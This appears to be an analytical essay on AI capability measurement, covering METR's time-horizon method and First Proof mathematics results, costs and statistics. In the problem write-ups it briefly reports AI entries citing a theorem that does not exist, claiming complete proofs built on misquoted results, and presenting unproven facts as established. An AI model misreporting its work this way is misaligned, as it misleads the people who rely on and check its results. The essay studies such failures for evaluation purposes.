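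The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. A month later METR called the set nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein, who works at METR, wrote in a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, his colleague, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12 hours literally.

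In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set of tasks on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

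### Horizons for school mathematics

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to existing benchmarks in other fields. The two mathematical ones were the contest problems in MATH and a mock version of the AIME. METR did not commission new human tests for either.

| | MATH | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Human times | One METR researcher timed himself on 28 practice questions | The same researcher estimated how to divide up a 180-minute exam |
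| Allowance for failed attempts | His own success rate at each of five levels | An estimated success rate, from 98% on question 1 to 10% on question 15 |
| AI results | A public leaderboard | Epoch AI's tests |

The researcher, Thomas Kwa, got 24 of the 28 MATH questions right without a calculator. For the mock AIME, he drew on his experience of taking the real exam four times and assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest. This gives about 5 minutes for the shortest and 24 for the longest.

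These times do not yet account for people who fail. METR's adjusted time is the total time people would spend if they tried the question one after another until somebody solved it. If one person in ten solves the last question and each attempt takes 24 minutes, the adjusted time is about four hours. An AI can therefore have a horizon of more than an hour on an exam that allows less than half an hour per question. This is a sensible way to count failures, but most of the four hours comes from the guess that one person in ten succeeds.

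METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in contest mathematics, science questions and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. On the mock AIME, the doubling time was about three months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Those for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. The mathematics figures describe models from 2025 or earlier on school contests, so they provide little evidence about research problems.

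The method is unreliable when human time has little effect on success, as one case in the comparison shows. METR used the length of a video as the human time for questions about it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that shallow trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR leaves out a benchmark if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. When β is 0.25, doubling the human time divides the odds of success by only 1.28.

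### From a FrontierMath score to a horizon

METR listed FrontierMath among the benchmarks it might try next, because its problems were much harder than those in other question-and-answer tests. Scores on FrontierMath's corrected Tier 4 are now so high that a time horizon calculated from them would be almost meaningless.

METR has a shortcut for benchmarks that publish only an overall score. It assumes that β is 0.6, as in its software tasks, and finds the horizon that would produce the score. Suppose, for simplicity, that every Tier 4 problem takes a specialist three working days, or 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, so its odds of success are 40 to 1. With β at 0.6, its horizon would be 71 times the length of a problem, or about 1,700 hours, which is ten months of full-time work.

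The score barely constrains Astra's horizon, because nearly all the problems are too easy for the model. If Astra had missed one more problem, its horizon would be about 740 hours. With the original score but a β of 1 instead of 0.6, it would be about 310 hours. If the problems took three weeks each, as Epoch AI's mention of "weeks" might suggest, all these figures would be five times higher. METR warns of large errors when it applies the shortcut to horizons far from a benchmark's typical task length.

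### Too few long tasks

Critics have made a similar point about the software results. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks in METR's original set that take humans between one and four hours, the range where the best models improved during 2025. A model that happened to do well on a few of those tasks could get a much longer time horizon.

The best model's horizon can even fall when it succeeds on more tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. With more tasks of 20 or 50 hours, the curve would depend less on results from short tasks.

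METR agrees that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals account for it. Kwa and colleagues also trust the growth rate more than any single horizon, since a set of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. It found that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

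But the reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the growth rate. The same could easily happen in mathematics, where an editor would naturally send the hardest problem to the best specialist available.

A growth rate that is reliable so far may still be a poor basis for forecasts. Jonas Moss (2026) found in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that four growth curves fitted the software results equally well but gave different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

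### Narrow ranges and uneven steps

β is hard to estimate from problems with similar human times. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems that take a specialist one week and ten that take five weeks. If β is 0.6, an AI that solves half of the five-week problems should solve about eight of the one-week problems. The difference between five successes and eight could easily be luck. The researchers would have to assume a value for β, as METR does when it has only an overall score.

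The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

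Outside that range the relationship was close to a straight line, so the flat stretch does not undermine METR's finding of rapid growth overall. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line continues for tasks longer than those in the set. Research problems that take weeks or months would be much longer than those tasks.

### Length mixed with difficulty

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. GPT-5 has a time horizon of a little over two hours. Among METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, another third never, and the rest some of the time. Its 50% chance of solving a two-hour task is therefore an average across the group, and its success rate on most of the individual tasks is far from 50%.

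Moss argues that METR's method ignores this variation and so overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. METR's own tests suggest that random errors in human times make the 80% horizon too low, perhaps by 20%. Both effects could be present, since they have different causes. Either way, the 80% horizon is less trustworthy than the 50% one. When METR compared reasonable ways to fit the curve, the choice of method lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

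Longer tasks may also be harder for reasons other than their length. METR suspects this is true of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which success falls especially steeply as human time increases. In mathematics, a problem might take a specialist a week because it needs an idea that few people would have, or because it needs 40 hours of routine calculation. A computer could do the calculation in seconds, but both problems would count as equally hard in a time horizon.

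METR's definition of a long task excludes work that people can easily split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR calls the time a task takes humans "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models".

### What a horizon adds to a plain score

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. The ranking of models and the shape of the trend therefore depend mostly on which tasks the models solve. When METR uses only an overall score and an assumed slope, as in the Tier 4 calculation, the horizon is only the score converted into time.

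Measuring in human time is still useful. Kwa and colleagues wanted to place GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 on the same scale, and no single ordinary benchmark can compare models that far apart. But METR itself recommends reporting plain percentages when human time predicts success poorly. That seems right, and it would apply to a mathematics benchmark too.

A time scale based on human solve times also depends on whose times are used. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict but was worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses an alternative definition of the horizon, under which Claude Opus 4.5's figure falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would have done about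 twice as well as METR's did on the longest tasks.

### What a sound mathematics horizon would need

For research mathematics, the first decision would be whose time to measure. For Schwartz's √3 problem, the person timed could be a graduate student who knows Schwartz's Möbius band proof or one who doesn't. Either is reasonable, but the choice would have to be the same for every problem in a benchmark. METR uses the time of a skilled person new to the project. In mathematics, that might be a specialist in the right field who has not read the papers closest to the problem.

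Several such people would then have to attempt each problem without AI and without knowing the solution. Failed attempts would have to count too, including the hours spent before giving up. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts raised METR's horizons by 28–47%. The effect would probably be larger for research problems, because most people who try one may never solve it.

The problems would also have to range from an hour to at least a month, with enough at each length to estimate β, which would be expensive. Suppose a benchmark has 20 problems that take an hour, 20 that take a working day and 20 that take a month of 167 working hours, and three specialists try each one. If they take about the expected time, the total is 10,560 hours, more than four times the hours METR's testers spent on the original software study. The month-long problems account for 95% of the total.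 Guessing their solve times would save money, but those times matter most for the best models.

To measure the models, the editors would need several runs per problem under fixed conditions, on problems that the models had not seen. They could not select problems on the basis that current models fail to solve them. The set would still have to include some problems that the best model cannot solve, which Tier 4 no longer does.

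Even with all this, the horizon would mean little if β were close to zero, and we can only estimate β from the AI's results.

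## Whether human solve time predicts what AI can prove

The second First Proof batch, from June 2026, allows a rough estimate of how AI success in research mathematics varies with human solve time. Before the official test, the authors recorded how hard they thought each problem was, often by giving the time they had spent on it.

The test included four systems, three of which run mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. OpenAI's entry prompted the model once per problem. The other two are harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, split up the work and check the results. One is ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the other is from UCLA. The fourth system, Princeton's Momus, is a harness around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Momus team reported technical faults that corrupted parts of its run.

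The table sets the authors' statements beside the verdicts, both published by Abouzaid and colleagues.

| | Authors and field | Difficulty stated before the test | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kalociński and Slaman, computability theory | Several days | ProofCouncil, UCLA, OpenAI |
| 2 | Schwartz, discrete geometry | Possibly years, but fairly quick for a good student who knows his earlier proof | ProofCouncil, UCLA, OpenAI |
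| 3 | Milojević and Sudakov, discrete probability | No time; "a nice note" rather than a breakthrough | ProofCouncil |
| 4 | Guth, metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of his working time | None |
| 5 | Butkovsky, Mattingly and Zambotti, random heat equations | 4–5 weeks | ProofCouncil |
| 6 | Greene and McCoy, lattice theory | 4–5 months | UCLA, OpenAI |
| 7 | Sarkar, combinatorial topology | 3–4 hours | All four |
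| 8 | Payne and Wang, matroids | No time; odds of 40–70% for AI, depending on the step | None |
| 9 | Corteel and Lentfer, algebraic combinatorics | No time; "not too long" once you know the trick | ProofCouncil, UCLA, OpenAI |
| 10 | Kunnawalkam Elayavalli, von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student in the field | None |

ProofCouncil received passing grades on six problems, the UCLA system and OpenAI's entry on five each, and Momus on one. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. It did at least as well as OpenAI's entry on every other problem, so the organisers think it could plausibly have solved Problem 6 too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore credits the best system with "six or seven" problems.

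### Months of human work, solved flawlessly

Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy reported the longest solve time, but both systems that passed on their problem got the top verdict. The problem starts with a tree, which is a connected set of points and edges without closed circuits. Every point has a whole-number weight. Adding and subtracting copies of the points produces a grid of vectors called a lattice. A point's weight is its squared length, two points joined by an edge have a product of −1, and all other pairs have a product of 0. A point is irreducible if it is not the sum of two nonzero vectors in the lattice whose product is 0 or more. The task is to prove that if exactly one point has a weight smaller than its number of edges, and every nonzero vector has a positive squared length, then at least one point is irreducible.

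The proof is easy in a small case where a central point is joined to three others and all four have weight 2. The centre has three edges, so it is the exceptional point. Every nonzero vector in this lattice has an even squared length, which must be at least 2. If the centre were the sum of two such vectors with an inner product of 0 or more, its squared length would be at least 4, but it is only 2, so the centre is irreducible. In general, squared lengths can be odd as well as even, and this argument fails.

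Greene and McCoy's 4–5 months covered more than this proof. They worked on a larger question, the Neumann–Zagier conjecture, through the summer of 2020 and settled a special case. They returned to it for a few weeks in autumn 2023 and realised that they could prove something stronger. Much of that time probably went into working out what to prove, whereas the AI systems were given the statement. All three referees judged both solutions correct and complete. One noted that OpenAI's entry used the same general strategy as the human proof, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

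This result would be surprising if AI success fell with human time as it does on METR's software tasks. With a slope β of 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week would solve a three-and-a-half-hour problem like Sarkar's 89% of the time, but a problem that takes four and a half months only 7% of the time. Three systems submitted a solution to Greene and McCoy's problem, and two of them solved it.

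### Two weeks for Guth, three hours for Sarkar

Larry Guth's problem took him far less time, roughly three to four full days of work spread over two weeks, and no system made substantial progress on it. It concerns maps that wrap one four-dimensional box onto another without increasing the area of any surface inside. The solver has to prove that if the first box's shortest side is much smaller than the second's, the side lengths satisfy at least one of two inequalities. Guth proved this by studying what remains of each box after removing a smaller piece, which he considered the main novelty.

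The four systems failed in different ways. ProofCouncil went somewhat beyond the existing literature, then reduced the problem to a complicated inequality that it acknowledged it could not justify. The UCLA system proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. OpenAI's entry quoted a theorem that would have settled the question almost immediately, but the earlier Guth paper it cited contains no such theorem. Momus relied on two inequalities that cannot be right, because doubling the size of both boxes multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32.

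Sucharit Sarkar's problem is to decide whether a newly defined space is always contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point. He and his co-authors took about an hour to prove that every loop in the space can shrink to a point. They then spent two to three hours trying to prove the next step before looking for a counterexample, which they found immediately. ProofCouncil showed that the space can be the surface of a sphere. Any loop on a sphere can shrink to a point, but the sphere itself cannot, which explains why the authors' first result had seemed so promising.

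All four systems found a counterexample, so the short human solve time was a good predictor for this problem. But Sarkar's hours don't include the time he and his colleagues spent inventing and understanding the definition. A mathematician new to the problem would also need time to understand the definition.

### The odds Payne and Wang gave

Sam Payne and Jidong Wang estimated AI's chances of solving their problem instead of how long a human would take. The problem is about matroids, structures that capture the idea of independence in algebra and in networks. They asked whether an order-reversing symmetry of one collection of objects extends to a larger collection, and the answer is yes. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of realising that it does and constructing the larger symmetry, and a 40–50% chance of clearly verifying that the construction works.

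If the second figure assumes success at the first stage, the chance of a complete solution is between 24% and 35%. Four independent systems with a 30% chance each would all fail about 24% of the time, so the result does not show that the estimate was badly wrong. If Payne and Wang meant a 45% chance of a complete solution, all four would fail about 9% of the time.

They seem to have been right about where the difficulty lay. Momus's entry was an attempted proof that the answer was no. OpenAI's entry covered the easy material at length but had one vague paragraph on the crucial step. ProofCouncil's entry presented an essential fact as already in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time on this and concluded that the fact is probably true, but that nobody has published a proof and that finding one would take substantial work. The UCLA system came closest, with useful ideas but major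 gaps in two lemmas.

### Schwartz's Möbius band

A Möbius band is a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist. Richard Schwartz proved that a smooth band made from paper one unit wide must be longer than √3 units, about 1.73. Mathematicians already knew of bands only slightly longer than this, whose shapes approach a strip folded flat into a triangle. His proof requires little beyond undergraduate mathematics, but nobody before him had known how to use the fact that the band does not pass through itself.

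Schwartz's theorem is about paper, which bends but doesn't stretch. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a strip cut into triangles, where the map into space shortens the side of each triangle that lies on the strip's border and lengthens the other two. The solver had to prove that √3 is still the limit. The theorem doesn't apply directly to these distorted triangles, so a system had to either find its own proof or recognise that Schwartz's proof was relevant, understand it and adapt it.

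The translated proof has two parts. The first part proves a lower bound of √3. The solver finds two line segments across the strip whose images in space lie in one plane, at right angles and without crossing. Comparing their lengths with the piece of strip that the first segment cuts off gives a plane geometry problem whose answer is √3. The second part constructs bands whose lengths are arbitrarily close to √3.

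Three systems translated Schwartz's argument for the first part, while Momus applied Schwartz's theorem where it does not hold. The second part left more room for originality, and ProofCouncil surprised the reviewers by building a band from six triangles. Schwartz had written beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own, but no system produced one, at least for the lower bound.

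How impressive the three AI systems' result looks depends on which human solve time it is compared with. It looks extraordinary against the four years Schwartz spent on the original, but only useful, and within many people's ability, if the comparison is with a student who already knows his proof.

### A correlation from six problems

Six of the ten statements give a time that can be ranked. Five are the authors' reports of their own work, and the one for Problem 10 is a guess at how long a graduate student would take. The table ranks the problems by time, shortest first, and by pass rate, lowest first. The two problems that nobody solved share ranks 1 and 2 for pass rate.

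| Problem | Time | Rank by time | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, Sarkar | 3–4 hours | 1 | 4 of 4 | 6 |
| 4, Guth | 3–4 full days | 2 | 0 of 4 | 1.5 |
| 1, Kalociński and Slaman | Several days | 3 | 3 of 4 | 5 |
| 10, Kunnawalkam Elayavalli | 2–3 weeks | 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.5 |
| 5, Butkovsky, Mattingly and Zambotti | 4–5 weeks | 5 | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| 6, Greene and McCoy | 4–5 months | 6 | 2 of 3 | 4 |

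Spearman's rank correlation compares two such orders. It is +1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, so it would be close to −1 here if AI reliably did worse on problems that take people longer. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 43.5, and the standard formula gives 1 − (6 × 43.5)/(6 × 35), or −0.24. Correcting for the tie gives −0.26, a weak relationship in the expected direction.

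Small and reasonable changes to the data move the result a long way:

| Change to the calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.26 |
| Count Guth's time as two calendar weeks | −0.46 |
| Leave out Sarkar's problem | +0.31 |
| Leave out Momus | +0.03 |
| Add Schwartz's problem at four years | −0.07 |
| Add Schwartz's problem at a day or two | −0.51 |

Leaving out Momus is easy to justify because it had technical faults and the other three systems share a base model. Without Momus, the relationship disappears. The two rows for Schwartz's problem differ only in whose solve time they use, but give almost opposite impressions of whether solve time matters.

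Six problems are too few to show whether human solve time predicts AI success. Randomly shuffling the pass rates among them would produce a correlation of −0.26 or lower about a third of the time. Statistical significance at the 5% level would require a correlation of about 0.84 or stronger in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to +0.7, so the data are compatible both with human time being an excellent predictor and with AI doing better on problems that take people longer.

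If the true correlation were −0.26, a test would need about 110 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At ten problems per batch, that would take about eleven batches, provided every author gives a usable time.

The organisers' screening could also have weakened the relationship. They kept problems only if the models they tried failed to solve them within half an hour, so problems that are quick for humans and easy for AI had little chance of getting in. Suppose AI solves nearly all one-day problems and few one-month problems. After screening, the remaining one-day problems would mostly be the unusual ones that AI finds hard, so their difficulty for AI would be closer to that of the one-month problems than is usual for one-day problems. The correlation could therefore be weak among screened problems even if it is stronger in mathematics generally.

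### February and October

The first batch, in February 2026, adds little to this comparison because the organisers didn't grade it. In *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published their own solutions and discussed the best answers they had obtained from public AI systems. OpenAI believed that at least five of its ten attempts were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). But OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and Silicon Reckoner points out that the rules forbade such human input. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and sometimes could not easily tell how much of the work mathematicians had done. These difficulties led them to run and grade the later tests themselves.

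In October, First Proof gave ten new problems to five systems. Three of them used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| System | Main model | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with help from others | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

First Proof counts ProofCouncil's total of nine as two more than in June. The published verdicts show an increase of three, unless ProofCouncil gets credit for the problem it lost to server errors. Reviewers judged Humanize, the only entry built on an open-weight model, generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

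Jiang and colleagues report results for individual problems, which they refer to by short names. The results are detailed enough to work out which problems the two best systems solved.

| Problem | GPT-6 Astra | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|
| Rhizomic topology | Solved | Solved |
| Hyperfield cubes | Solved | Solved |
| Flow entropy | Failed | Solved |
| Tyurin mirrors | Failed | Solved |
| Darcy minimax | Failed | Solved |
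| Geodesic boundaries | Solved | Failed |
| SNC divisors and three others | Solved all four | Solved all four |

The two systems solved all ten problems between them. MerLean and Siege also got full marks on the rhizomic topology and hyperfield cubes problems, but only ProofCouncil solved the flow entropy problem or the Tyurin mirrors problem.

The table shows that AI systems can get different results on the same problem, which limits how well any description of a problem could predict success. GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil got different results on four of the ten problems, although ProofCouncil uses Astra as its base model. On geodesic boundaries, a single query to Astra succeeded where ProofCouncil's elaborate harness failed. MerLean also had Astra available but solved three fewer problems than Astra alone. A problem's human solve time is the same for all three systems, so it can't explain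 these differences.

The same was true in June. On the problem about random heat equations, ProofCouncil found a flawless proof by a different route from the authors' and proved a stronger intermediate result along the way. OpenAI's entry, which ran the same base model, claimed a complete proof but misquoted a result it relied on. The result holds "almost everywhere", but the proof needed it to hold everywhere. The UCLA system listed conditions that would have been sufficient but did not prove that any of them held.

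### Closeness to published arguments

Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that AI systems did best on problems structurally similar to results in the literature, and gave Schwartz's problem as their example. This agrees with much of what the referees reported. For Problem 1, the referees suspected that two of the systems had drawn on work by the logician Dan Turetsky without citing it. For Problem 9, one system clearly used a result by John Lentfer, also without crediting him.

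Problem 10 is harder to reconcile with this. Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zhiyuan Yang, who wrote the solution, describe it as adapting a published argument about groups to von Neumann algebras, which are more intricate. Three systems managed a similar translation for Schwartz's problem, but no system passed on Problem 10. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry both had a workable strategy but didn't prove the technical lemmas that the new setting requires. One referee thought an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's version.

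The authors' descriptions of novelty do not predict success either. For Problems 2, 9 and 10, the authors point to a particular published argument or result that supplies much of the solution, and systems passed on 6 of 12 attempts. For Problems 1, 5, 6 and 7, they stress that the argument, its application or the central definition is new, and systems passed on 10 of 15. Other readers might sort the descriptions differently, but they would have difficulty finding a strong advantage for the familiar-looking problems.

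A problem's closeness to existing work is more useful for explaining an AI's success than for predicting it, partly because authors don't always know how close their problem is. Ted Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński presented their example as a departure from the standard methods, but a referee then identified papers that would make the problem solvable in hours. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even when a solution is finished, it can be hard to judge whether it reproduces the literature or recombines it.

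### Time for someone who knows the literature

Human solve time may predict AI success better if it is the time needed by a person who already knows the most relevant papers. For four of the second-batch problems, an author or referee indicated that such a person would need only hours or finish fairly quickly. These are Problem 1 (for an expert in the right papers), Schwartz's problem (for a student who knows his proof), Sarkar's problem (for someone who has understood the definition) and Problem 9 (for someone who knows Lentfer's trick). AI systems passed in 13 of 16 attempts at these four problems and in 4 of 23 attempts at the other six.

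This would also explain why the two translation problems had different outcomes. Schwartz expected an informed student to finish fairly quickly, while Kunnawalkam Elayavalli expected a strong student in his field to take two to three weeks.

The contrast is probably less clear than it looks. Almost any proof can sound short once you know the trick, and anyone who groups the problems now already knows which ones AI solved. Nobody estimated how long an informed specialist would need to prove Greene and McCoy's lemma, given the exact statement. A few days would fit the pattern, but three months would make the lemma a serious exception. First Proof could test this by asking future contributors, before the AI systems run, how long their own work took and how long an expert would need starting from the exact statement and the closest papers.

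### Problems that ask for an example

The type of problem may also matter. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) reports more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro over 12 months, in combinatorics, number theory, analysis and other fields, and calls AI strikingly successful at constructing them. The paper is a collection of successes, so it can't give a success rate. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that a system can try many candidates, and checking a good one is often much easier than proving a general theorem.

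In the second batch, Problems 1 and 7 each mainly require constructing one suitable object, and Problem 9 requires a combinatorial description of certain numbers. Systems passed on 10 of 12 attempts at these three problems, compared with 7 of 27 at the rest. But Payne and Wang's question can also be read as requiring an object, a symmetry with certain properties, and including it lowers the first figure to 10 of 16. Constructing that symmetry was the easier half of the problem, and verifying it took a long technical argument that no system completed.

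### What other AI systems can do

The best predictor in these data is whether other AI systems can solve the problem. By September 2026, Jiang and colleagues had results on the second-batch problems for four more systems, including their own Ansatz, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All four systems passed on Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, the same problems that at least three systems had solved in June. Three systems passed on Problems 5 and 6, two passed on Payne and Wang's problem, and only Ansatz passed on the remaining three, with a partial answer on Problem 3.

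The rank correlation between June's pass rates and the later ones is 0.91 across all ten problems. On the six problems with usable human times it is 0.97, well above the threshold of about 0.84. Six problems are therefore enough to detect a very strong relationship, but human solve times don't correlate that strongly with pass rates.

Several limitations somewhat weaken the evidence of agreement between AI systems. Most of the June systems used an OpenAI model, as did Ansatz, so the correlation may partly reflect what is hard for OpenAI's models in particular. AI models, rather than referees, judged Ansatz's solutions. First Proof had published the human solutions in June, so Ansatz's model may have seen them in training, although it had no web access during the test.

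Ansatz's effort can also be measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It used about 12 million on Greene and McCoy's problem, the fewest for any of the ten, and 281 million on Guth's, where its first attempt failed and a continuation succeeded. On the six problems with human times, the rank correlation between time and tokens is −0.37, so the problems that took people longer tended to take Ansatz fewer tokens. Six problems are too few to make much of the negative sign. But in June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures would have been a better guide than human solve times to which problem would give the next AI system the most trouble.

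## How long AI systems take and what a solution costs

Ansatz took 49 minutes on Problem 1 of the second First Proof batch and 44 minutes on Problem 10, but Jiang and colleagues counted 53 million tokens for Problem 1, twice as many as for Problem 10. Ansatz can have ten copies of a model working at once, so the amount of work it does per minute can vary widely.

### Why run time is a poor match for human hours

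Suppose a system needs 100 half-hour attempts to solve a problem. The attempts take 50 hours if they run one after another, or half an hour if they all run at once. The amount of computing and the cost are about the same either way, so the run time can give a misleading impression of how much work the solution took. Faster chips or less busy servers would also shorten the run time without making the model any better at mathematics.

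Abouzaid and colleagues published run times, tokens and costs for the second batch. Tokens written include the model's reasoning.

| System | Run time | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 22.9 hours | 289 million | 19 million | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 23.1 hours | 39 million | 20 million | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5.8 hours | 1.1 million | 0.5 million | $117 |
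| Momus | 7.8 hours | 37 million | 78 million | $1,014 |

These run times aren't comparable. The three harnesses worked on their problems in parallel, and their run times cover the whole session, whereas ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's 5.8 hours is the sum of its times on nine problems, about 39 minutes each. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6, which ProofCouncil lost to server errors, came from a separate, untimed retry.

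Token counts don't depend on waiting times or the number of machines, but tokens from different models aren't equivalent. Momus wrote four times as many tokens as ProofCouncil for about a third of the cost, and passed on only one problem. ProofCouncil read far more tokens than the other systems, but most were cached text, which the provider had already processed for an earlier request and charged much less for.

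All the systems can be compared by cost in dollars, but the comparison changes when prices change. In general tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort used fewer tokens per task than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about 60% more, so which model is more efficient depends on whether efficiency is measured in tokens or dollars.

### Limits on tokens, time and money

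FrontierMath limits the number of tokens a model can use on each problem, counting both the text it reads and the text it writes. According to Epoch AI, a model that has used 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message, and if it reaches 1,000,000 without submitting one, the attempt ends with no credit. Each Python calculation can run for at most 30 seconds and keeps nothing in memory for the next one, so a model can't leave a long search running.

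Under the old limit of 100,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 and exceeded the limit on 3% of the problems. With a limit ten times higher, it never ran out of tokens and scored 29%. Even if the extra tokens had let it solve every problem on which it had exceeded the old limit, that would explain only three of the four points, so some of the improvement was probably ordinary variation between runs.

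First Proof gives each system 24 hours for all ten problems and doesn't limit tokens, which favours systems that do a lot in parallel. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system each used about 23 hours in the second batch.

A longer time limit might have added a few solutions, but with many more tokens per solution. In Jiang and colleagues' own test on the second batch, Ansatz solved eight problems completely on the first pass, using 584 million tokens, or 73 million per solution. When they let it continue without a time limit on the two it had missed, it used another 338 million tokens and solved one. On the third batch, a longer limit also raised its total from eight to nine, as judged by a model.

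A third option is to cap spending, as Adamczewski and Bloom do at $300 per Erdős conjecture. This is probably the fairest way to compare systems on a given day, but $300 will buy more computing whenever prices fall.

### What First Proof's solutions cost

The cost per correct solution is each system's cost divided by the number of problems it solved. For the second batch, the counts below are the numbers of passing grades in the published verdicts. ProofCouncil's count of six therefore excludes Problem 6, for which the organisers record no output. The third-batch counts and costs come from First Proof.

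| Batch | System | Total cost | Correct | Cost per correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | 5 | $23 |
| Second | ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 6 | $531 |
| Second | UCLA | $4,799 | 5 | $960 |
| Second | Momus | $1,014 | 1 | $1,014 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra | $36 | 7 | $5 |
| Third | ProofCouncil | $1,888 | 9 | $210 |
| Third | Humanize | about $2,000 | 0 | none |

If ProofCouncil got credit for Problem 6, its cost per solution in the second batch would fall to about $455.

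The last few solutions cost more than these averages suggest. In the second batch, ProofCouncil cost $3,069 more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and solved one more problem. In the third, it cost $1,852 more than Astra and solved two more, or $926 for each extra solution. Because the systems differ by only one or two problems, a single lucky or unlucky attempt would change these figures a lot.

The second batch also has costs for individual problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent between $8 and $16 on every problem, whether or not it succeeded. ProofCouncil's spending ranged from $36 to $951:

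| Problems | ProofCouncil's cost |
|---|---|
| Four that both systems solved (1, 2, 7 and 9) | $215 |
| Two that only ProofCouncil solved (3 and 5) | $1,025 |
| Three that neither solved (4, 8 and 10) | $1,945 |

About 60% of the money went to failed attempts. A mathematician who tried ChatGPT first and knew which five of its ten answers were wrong could save a little by using ProofCouncil only on those problems. Running ProofCouncil on those five cost $2,970 and produced two solutions, or $1,485 each. Identifying the wrong answers, however, took a group of specialists.

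Checking a solution may cost much more than generating it. If each of the 30 referees worked two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours per solution. At $50 an hour, checking a solution would cost around $600, compared with the $12 it cost ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to write one.

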